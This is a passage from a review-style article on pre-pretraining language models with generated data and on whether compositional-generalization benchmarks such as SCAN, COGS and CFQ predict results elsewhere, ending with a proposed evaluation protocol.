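The researchers also combined the attention layers of a model trained on Set with the feed-forward layers of a model trained on the automaton. The combined model averaged 89 percent over four tasks (retrieval, two kinds of addition, and sorting), compared with 81 percent for the Set attention layers alone and 57 percent without pretraining. Layers trained separately on different generators can therefore be useful together, at least in very small models. Jiang and colleagues report the same experiment, but their report isn't independent confirmation because the two teams share most of their members.

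Jiang and colleagues found that, for ordinary data, the most useful layers to carry over depended on the domain. Attention layers helped most with pure code, and feed-forward layers helped most with English. On C4, a model that kept only its feed-forward layers needed 42 percent of the usual text, compared with 55 percent when it kept everything. Mathematics word problems and commented code benefited most when both kinds of layer carried over.

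The result for English is evidence against the idea that the benefit lies mainly in attention heads. But in the automaton experiments of Lee and colleagues, resetting the attention layers did the most damage. The two studies used different generators and model sizes, so they don't directly contradict each other, but neither supports a general rule about where the benefit is stored.

A gain in grammar might depend on which layers carry over. Jiang and colleagues report that models that kept only the feed-forward layers did better on BLiMP, but the scaling study always transferred the whole model.

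### How much is just a better start

The transfer experiments can also test whether the first stage helps only by giving the weights a better size. Shinnick and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer before the second stage, which keeps their overall size and spread but destroys any pattern in them. If only the size mattered, shuffling would not reduce the benefit.

Shuffling did a lot of harm on the retrieval test and on addition, but the shuffled models kept part of the benefit on sorting and natural text. The text result comes from a tiny model, but it means that a better start could explain some of the gain on natural text, which pre-pretraining is meant to improve. Jiang and colleagues present the shuffling test as evidence against this explanation, but they ran it only on small algorithmic tasks.

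Another experiment tested whether pretraining just makes attention sharper, so that each head concentrates on a few tokens. Encouraging sharp attention directly did not reproduce the gains from pretraining, and shuffling the tokens within the generated sequences removed them. So for these tasks, the gains depend on the order of tokens in the sequences, not just on practice at predicting tokens.

Random numbers provide another test because they contain no order to learn. Veitsman and colleagues at the University of Göttingen used them as a control in experiments with grammars, cellular automata, piano music and protein sequences. They trained models the size of GPT-2 small on each kind of data, reset the embedding table, and then trained them on English, Dutch and Chinese. Each result comes from five random seeds.

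Music, both versions of the grammar and the less noisy automata lowered the loss most. The two grammar versions gave almost identical results, so making some tokens much more common than others had almost no effect. The advantage from the noisier automata, which had 256 states, was gone after 220 million tokens. Proteins and random numbers gave small but consistent improvements.

The gain from random numbers supports the better-start explanation, but it was much smaller than the gain from music or grammars. Hu and colleagues found that random integers made their model worse, so the gain doesn't occur in every setup. The larger gains are hard to attribute to the poor starting values that Stern and colleagues identified, because the Göttingen models already used the smaller standard deviation of 0.02.

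Veitsman and colleagues then measured how far the attention weights moved during training on language. They define the weight shift as

shift = ‖W_after − W_before‖ / ‖W_before‖,

where the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared weights. If the weights have a size of 10 before training and change by 3.4, the shift is 0.34, which is about the average for the best first stages that used grammars, music or automata. Across the different first stages, a smaller shift went with a lower loss (r = 0.96).

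They interpret this as a sign that the first stage moves the weights closer to values that suit language. That is plausible, but the shift could also be smaller because the first stage made the weights larger, so that the same change is a smaller fraction of their starting size. The noisy automata are some evidence against this simpler explanation. Training on them changed the weights a great deal in the first stage, yet the weights shifted as much during language training as they did in models with no first stage. The correlation doesn't show whether the model starts with grammar, retrieval or just better-sized weights, since all three could reduce the change needed.

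### Lower loss without better language skills

Almost none of this made a clear difference on the linguistic benchmarks. Veitsman and colleagues estimated the effects with a statistical model that accounts for differences between tasks and languages. The table shows their estimates in percentage points, with 95 percent intervals, for models tested without further training.

| First stage | Change | Interval |
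|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | +1.2 | 0.6 to 1.9 |
| Less noisy automata | +0.4 | −0.2 to 1.1 |
| Random numbers | −0.6 | −1.2 to 0.1 |

The estimates for the other generated and non-language data were close to zero. Even on syntax tests alone, no first stage improved scores by more than two points.

The benchmarks may be too coarse to detect the effect. Wikipedia lowered the loss far more than any non-language data, but raised the scores by only about a point. A first stage with a smaller effect on loss might raise them by half a point, which is too small to distinguish from zero with these intervals. The results show that loss is a poor guide to small differences in benchmark scores, but not that the models learned nothing useful for those tests.

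The advantage of Wikipedia seems to conflict with the scaling study, where brackets did better than ordinary text. The difference is probably due to the amount of text in the second stage. The Göttingen corpus contains about 350 million tokens in three languages, so Wikipedia added a lot of new information. In the scaling study, the ordinary text in the first stage added only 5 percent to a corpus of 21 billion tokens. If this is right, generated sequences are a poor replacement for text when text is scarce, though they may still help when no more text is available.

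### Testing each outcome separately

An improvement in loss, retrieval or OOD generalization is weak evidence of an improvement in the other two. The average loss counts every token, while retrieval may matter for only a few. Suppose 2 percent of the tokens in a text repeat something from much earlier. If the loss on those tokens falls by 1, the average falls by just 0.02. A reduction of 0.03 on the other tokens would lower the average more without any improvement in retrieval. A test of retrieval therefore has to score the repeated tokens separately.

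Even a perfect retrieval score is not evidence of OOD generalization if the training and test data come from the same distribution. Jiang and colleagues trained and tested their models for retrieval on sequences with 30 pairs, so the rise from about 10 percent to 98 percent after pretraining on k-Dyck is an in-distribution gain. Training on 30 pairs and testing on 60 would show whether the models can also retrieve values from longer sequences.

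Testing compositional generalization requires a separate experiment. An experimenter could pretrain one group of models on brackets and another on ordinary text, and start a third from random weights. They would then train all three on the 72 commands without "jump twice" and test them on the 18 that contain it. They would also compare the groups on randomly held-out commands, to rule out a general difference in how well they learned the task. Each group would need many seeds, because models that do equally well in-distribution can differ widely on new combinations. Testing which of two rules a model prefers would require another experiment, with training data that fit both rules.

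Lindemann's experiment with generated syntax trees comes closest to this design, since he tested his models on sentences with new structures. But he chose the generator to suit that task, so the improvement he found doesn't show that brackets or automata would have the same effect.

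## Whether results on generated data predict results elsewhere

A score on generated data is exact, but researchers usually want to draw a conclusion about something other than the generator. They then rely on at least one of three claims:

- The test measures what its name says. For example, low scores on a composition test come from trouble with composition, and not from the notation or the training settings.
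- The test ranks methods correctly. If one method beats another on the generated data, it also does so on other data.
- The scores themselves carry over. A model that solves 80 percent of the generated problems solves about 80 percent of comparable problems elsewhere.

Each claim needs its own evidence. Ten methods could rank in the same order on generated and real data even if all ten scored 40 points higher on the real data. A test could also measure composition very well and still rank methods differently from a real task whose main difficulty is vocabulary.

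### Training settings that changed the result

Kim and Linzen's best networks averaged 35 percent accuracy on the COGS generalization set. A year later, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber reached 81 percent with a Transformer of the same basic design (*The Devil is in the Detail*, 2021).

Much of the gain came from training for longer. Kim and Linzen had used early stopping, which ends training when results on in-distribution examples stop improving. Their networks solved nearly all of those examples long before accuracy on the gaps stopped rising. When Csordás and colleagues turned off early stopping in the original code and changed nothing else, accuracy on the gaps rose to 65 percent. Some of the gain also came from the relative size of the vectors for words and for positions. Three ways of scaling these vectors each gave 100 percent accuracy in-distribution, but 62, 78 and 80 percent on the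 gaps. The original setup was also very sensitive to the random seed. Changing the seed from 1 to 2 produced a score of 2.5 percent.

Every setting looked perfect in-distribution, so Csordás and colleagues compared settings on the test questions themselves. The 81 percent may be somewhat too high, because they could pick settings that happened to suit this test. They recommend that future datasets include a separate validation set for generalization. This concern applies less to the early-stopping result because it involved a single change.

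They also explain part of the failure on SCAN's length split, where networks often stop writing too early. A Transformer needs some way to represent word order. Absolute encoding gives each position its own vector, so a model can learn to stop at particular positions. Relative encoding represents only the distance between tokens. When the training commands required up to 26 actions, an ordinary Transformer got 29 percent of the longer test commands right, and one with relative encoding got 61 percent. A variant that also reused the same weights in every layer got 100 percent.

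At SCAN's original cutoff of 22 actions, relative encoding raised accuracy only from 0 to 20 percent. Csordás and colleagues point out that 80 percent of the test commands at this cutoff need combinations of rules that never occur in training. The other 20 percent are only longer, so a model that solved just those would also score 20 percent. The "length" split therefore tests composition at least as much as length.

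### The notation of COGS

In *ReCOGS*, Wu, Manning and Potts present three experiments on how the format of the COGS formulas affects scores. Every label in a formula consists of an "x", an underscore and a number. Removing the "x" and the underscore does not change the meaning, but it raised a Transformer's accuracy from 62 to 81 percent on sentences whose object is a name that appears only by itself in the training data. They suspect that "x" was so common that the network tended to write it where a name belongs. In the training data, "x" follows a comma 44,846 times, while Emma, the most frequent name, does so 4,279 times.

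The next experiment separated depth from length. Wu and colleagues joined existing training sentences into longer examples and renumbered the labels, without adding deeper nesting. The networks then handled deeper nesting far better than any previously published system. Kim and Linzen had found few errors with the right structure but the wrong numbers, which suggested that labels weren't the problem. But a network may produce a completely wrong formula when it reaches a position it has never trained on, and their count would miss this. The longer examples supplied both new labels and new positions, so the experiment can't show which had caused more errors.

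The last experiment concerned phrases such as "on the plate", which modify only objects in training and subjects in the test. Objects usually come late in a sentence and labels record word positions, so the nouns these phrases modify in training have only fairly high position numbers. Wu and colleagues moved the object to the front in 5 percent of the relevant training sentences, as in "The cake on the plate Noah ate", so that some modified nouns had low numbers but were still objects. A Transformer's accuracy rose from 0 to 19 percent.

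It reached 83 percent when they instead added sentences like "A leaf painting the spaceship froze" and used the same symbol for both kinds of modifier. They conclude that the labels caused most of the original failure. However, the added sentences also show that subjects can have modifiers, which is what the original split withholds. The 19 percent result is better evidence about the effect of labels, and it leaves most of the failure unexplained.

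The revised dataset uses random numbers as labels and accepts any consistent renumbering. It is harder than COGS overall, because the numbers in COGS followed word order, which had also given models a useful clue. On modified subjects, recurrent networks averaged 13.4 percent and Transformers 4.5 percent. Both had scored 0 in the original format, so COGS couldn't rank them. A reviewer worried that researchers might keep adjusting the format until their scores rose. Wu and colleagues accept the risk but argue that such changes are legitimate as long as the formulas keep their meaning.

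### Whether benchmarks rank methods in the same order

In *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023) measured how well benchmarks of composition agree with one another by comparing six approaches on 18 splits of four datasets. Two of the datasets, SCAN and COGS, are generated. The other two are GeoQuery (880 questions about US geography) and Spider (4,376 questions to a variety of databases), in which the model has to turn questions written by people into database queries.

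A Transformer and two LSTMs start from random weights, and one of the LSTMs reads the input in both directions. T5 and BART are pretrained language models. Neural-BTG combines a parser with a neural network and is meant to be good at composition. The researchers trained each LSTM with five random seeds and each of the other approaches with three.

Their measure, concurrence, is the correlation between the approaches' scores on two splits. They mainly use a rank correlation called Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of approaches and checks whether both splits put the same one ahead. Without ties,

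τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs.

Six approaches make 15 pairs. If 10 pairs are in the same order on two splits and 5 are in opposite orders, τ is (10 − 5)/15, or 0.33. τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 on average for unrelated ones. The table gives the average τ values and the share of pairs in the same order that each value implies.

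| Splits compared | Average τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| A split with itself, different seeds | 0.76 | 88% |
| Two human-written splits | 0.54 | 77% |
| Two generated splits | 0.22 | 61% |
| One generated, one human-written | 0.19 | 60% |

Only 10 of the 153 pairs of splits reached 0.7, the researchers' threshold for high agreement. Using the same kind of split didn't raise agreement much. The average was 0.38 for different splits of one dataset and 0.32 for the same kind of split on different datasets. For length splits the average was 0.16. Some of the highest values were between an ordinary random split and a composition split, which suggests that agreement in those pairs reflects general ability more than composition.

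### Few methods and near-ties

These averages are weaker evidence against generated tests than they look, because they come from only six approaches. For two unrelated rankings of six items, τ has a standard deviation of 0.35, and at least 13 of the 15 pairs will be in the same order 3 percent of the time. Averaging over many pairs of splits makes the result steadier, but all 153 comparisons use the same six approaches, so a different six could shift all the averages together.

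Near-ties are a bigger problem. The table shows average accuracy on four of the splits. The GeoQuery and Spider results are from a version of the maximum compound divergence split adapted to human-written data.

| Approach | SCAN "jump" | COGS gaps | GeoQuery | Spider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, one direction | 0.4% | 21.3% | 35.8% | 4.6% |
| LSTM, both directions | 0.0% | 14.8% | 37.1% | 6.0% |
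| Transformer | 0.1% | 56.1% | 37.9% | 7.5% |
| T5 | 95.0% | 82.9% | 54.1% | 47.2% |
| BART | 0.4% | 78.6% | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| Neural-BTG | 0.0% | 2.8% | 36.9% | 5.5% |

On the "jump" split, five of the six approaches scored between 0 and 0.4 percent, so the order within 10 of the 15 pairs is due to chance. If a second split had the same pattern, with T5 far ahead and the others near zero, the two splits would agree on the 5 pairs that include T5 and on about half of the other 10. τ would then average only 0.33, even if both splits measured the same ability.

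Near-ties also affect comparisons between human-written datasets. The GeoQuery and Spider columns rank the six approaches in the same order, which would make τ equal to 1. But the study's concurrence for this pair, which reflects differences between seeds, is below 0.7. Four of the approaches are within about 2 points of one another on GeoQuery, so a new seed can easily reorder them.

Sun, Williams and Hupkes checked whether very high or very low scores explain the disagreement, and found almost no correlation between average accuracy and concurrence (r = 0.026). But scores near 0 and scores near 100 both produce near-ties, so agreement could be lowest at both extremes, a pattern that a linear correlation can miss. Average accuracy can also hide a near-tie among the other models when one model scores higher, as on the "jump" split, where the average is 16 percent entirely because of T5.

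SCAN also supplies 8 of the 10 generated splits, so it is involved in 64 of the 80 comparisons between generated and human-written data. It is the only one of the four datasets in which the answer is a list of actions rather than a formula or query. By the average scores above, COGS and GeoQuery give the same order for 13 of 15 pairs, for a τ of 0.73. The study is good evidence that a ranking on SCAN may not hold elsewhere, but much weaker evidence about generated data in general.

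### Spaces and made-up words

Details of scoring and vocabulary also changed the ranking. T5 scored 0 on COGS until the researchers set the scoring program to ignore misplaced spaces. T5 then ranked first among the six approaches.

They also replaced some of the words in COGS with meaningless strings. T5's accuracy on the gaps fell from 83 percent to about 50, below the Transformer trained from scratch, which stayed at 56 to 58 percent. On SCAN's "turn left" split, T5 fell from 70 percent to 20 or less. Much of T5's lead had apparently come from its familiarity with English words. However, the drop doesn't measure composition alone, since a random string of letters may also be harder for a pretrained model to learn than a word.

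More recent models are also sensitive to names. Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues gave the COGITAO grid puzzles to released models such as o3 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and the models did significantly better when the prompt named each transformation in plain words than when it used codes such as "t1".

### Methods that solved one benchmark

A method can also do well on a benchmark because its designers built it for that purpose. Furrer and colleagues tested a network called CGPS, which handles the identity of each word separately from the structure of the command. This suits SCAN's "jump" split, where the model has to treat "jump" like any other verb, and CGPS scored 98.8 percent. But it averaged 2.0 percent on SCAN's maximum compound divergence (MCD) splits and 7.1 percent on CFQ's MCD splits, where ordinary networks scored more than twice as high.

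Pretraining helped T5 on the "jump" split and CFQ, but not on SCAN's length split. The largest T5 model scored 2 percent on the length split, while the smallest, trained without pretrained weights, scored 19 percent.

Prompting methods had the same difficulty. Least-to-most prompting, which nearly solved SCAN, has a language model break a command into simpler ones and solve them in order. According to Mannekote, the same model had scored 16 percent on SCAN with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, but least-to-most prompting fell short on COGS and CFQ, whose sentences are harder to break up. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality ?* (2025) similarly argues that many methods that are nearly perfect on SCAN and COGS need additional training data, or changes to the architecture that nobody has shown to work beyond these benchmarks.

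### Scores in 2026

Most of these results come from networks from 2018 to 2023. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) gives newer scores for two released models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion. Fu and Liu fine-tuned each model on correct answers, then tried adding reinforcement learning with a reward for exactly correct answers. Each score is an average of three runs.

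| Split | Llama, fine-tuned | Llama, with RL | Qwen, fine-tuned | Qwen, with RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, length | 11.9% | 18.5% | 18.4% | 22.7% |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 69.0% | 71.5% | 78.1% | 79.1% |
| COGS gaps | 81.1% | 83.9% | 82.1% | 83.2% |
| CFQ, MCD average | 81.1% | 83.1% | 78.7% | 80.5% |
| GeoQuery, new query patterns | 50.4% | 52.5% | 73.7% | 75.3% |
| GeoQuery, length | 43.2% | 45.9% | 28.2% | 32.1% |

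Which model scores higher again depends on the dataset. With fine-tuning alone, Qwen led on four splits and Llama on two. But reinforcement learning improved both models on every split, generated or human-written. A ranking of training methods for the same model may therefore carry over between datasets better than a ranking of different models. Some of the gain could come from additional training, because the reinforcement learning started from an already fine-tuned model.

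The scores themselves don't carry over from one dataset to another. Llama got 12 percent on SCAN's length split and 43 percent on GeoQuery's. Progress since the early studies also varies by benchmark. On the CFQ splits, these models score about twice the 42 percent that Furrer and colleagues reached in 2020. On COGS, they are barely ahead of the small Transformer that Csordás and colleagues trained in 2021. On SCAN's length split, they score about the same as Lake and Baroni's recurrent network, which got 20.8 percent, even though least-to-most prompting had solved that split by 2022. A score therefore depends on how a model is used as well as on the model itself. Both models date from 2024 and are small, so these figures are a poor guide to the strongest models of 2026.

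SLOG, a successor to COGS, has 17 kinds of structural gap. *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (Wei, 2026) reports that a new parser scored 90.7 percent overall, compared with about 40 percent for both T5 and LLaMA in 2023. The parser uses a neural network to assign each content word one of 26 grammatical types and combines the types by fixed rules. On nested phrases like "on the plate", T5 got 93 percent right at a depth of 3 but 17 percent at depths of 5 to 12.

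Wei chose the types to cover the constructions in COGS and SLOG. The result shows that a system with suitable rules can handle most of what this generator produces. Ordinary English has many more constructions, so we can't predict from the score how well the parser would handle newspaper text.

### What generated tests can establish

The strongest argument for generated tests is that they let researchers find out why accuracy drops. Wu and colleagues could make training examples longer without making them deeper because they knew the rules behind every formula. In human-written text, deeper sentences also tend to be longer and to use different words, so a drop in accuracy has several possible causes. The faults in COGS are a reason to distrust its early scores, but researchers could identify those faults because the data was generated.

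A generated test can also refute a general claim with one counterexample. A Transformer that scores 81 percent refutes the claim that ordinary Transformers can't handle most of the gaps in COGS. Similarly, a network that has perfect in-distribution accuracy but fails on new combinations refutes the claim that such accuracy guarantees generalization. Both refutations hold whether or not the data resemble anything else, but they don't show how often models succeed or fail on other data. Zhao and colleagues' tests of larger models don't show this either, because they used the same letter strings.

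Reinforcement learning on ScaleLogic's generated problems, which use invented words, raised a model's scores on real mathematics and science benchmarks. This shows that the problems can teach a model something useful, but not that a model's score on them predicts its score elsewhere. Training on them could improve a model even if the models that score highest on them aren't the best at other tasks.

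In the ScaleLogic experiments, the model trained to imitate proofs scored higher on new ScaleLogic problems than the one trained by reinforcement learning, but far lower on the real benchmarks. Showing that scores on generated problems predict scores on real benchmarks would require testing many models on both.

### A protocol for one claim

A claim that a pretrained model generalizes to greater depth has to name the depths, for example that after fine-tuning on problems of depth 1 to 4, the model can solve problems of depth 8. Researchers can't rule out that the model saw deeper problems in pretraining, so to claim that it never did, they have to train a model from scratch.

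An evaluation can use two generators, one that produces chains of if-then rules like ScaleLogic's and another that produces arithmetic word problems in which each quantity depends on the one before. If the model succeeds on both, the result is less likely to depend on a peculiarity of one generator.

Each problem has two renderings, one in plain English and one in a compact notation with made-up names. Labels are random numbers from the same range at every depth, so deeper problems don't need new labels. The researcher fine-tunes separate copies of the model for each combination of generator and rendering, which makes four conditions.

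To check that the test is solvable, a separate solver confirms every answer, and another program confirms that every rule, word and label in the test also occurs in training.

As an in-distribution control, the researcher pads new problems of depth 1 to 4 with irrelevant statements until they are as long as the depth-8 problems, and pads some of the training problems in the same way. If the model solves the new padded problems but fails at depth 8, prompt length isn't the cause. Deeper problems may still need longer answers, so the training data should also include long answers made by joining several shallow problems.

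The researcher trains ten copies in each condition, each with a different random seed, for a fixed number of steps and reports every score. They choose the training settings using problems of depth 5 and test on depth 8 only once. Even if all ten runs in a condition succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 26 percent (the upper end of a one-sided 95 percent confidence interval).

To create a natural counterpart to the generated data, people write new word problems, and two annotators count the steps each problem needs. The researcher fine-tunes more copies of the model on problems with up to four steps, then tests them on other problems with four steps and with eight. With 200 eight-step test problems, the margin of error at 80 percent accuracy is about 6 percentage points.

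**A result that would refute the claim.** A model that solves 95 percent of problems at depth 4 and makes independent errors at a constant rate should solve 0.95², or about 90 percent, at depth 8. The researcher might allow for some extra errors and set the threshold at 80 percent. Before training begins, they publish this threshold, along with a minimum of 95 percent on the control and a requirement that at least nine of the ten runs in each condition pass.

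| Outcome | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The control is below 95% | The test is inconclusive, because the model hasn't mastered shallow problems of this length |
| The model passes in one rendering only | The claim is false as stated, and the failure depends on the wording or notation |
| The model passes on one generator only | The claim is false as stated, but may hold for that kind of problem |
| The model passes in all four conditions but fails on the human-written problems | The claim holds for the generated problems only |
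| The model passes everywhere | The claim survives for this model, this training and a depth of 8 |
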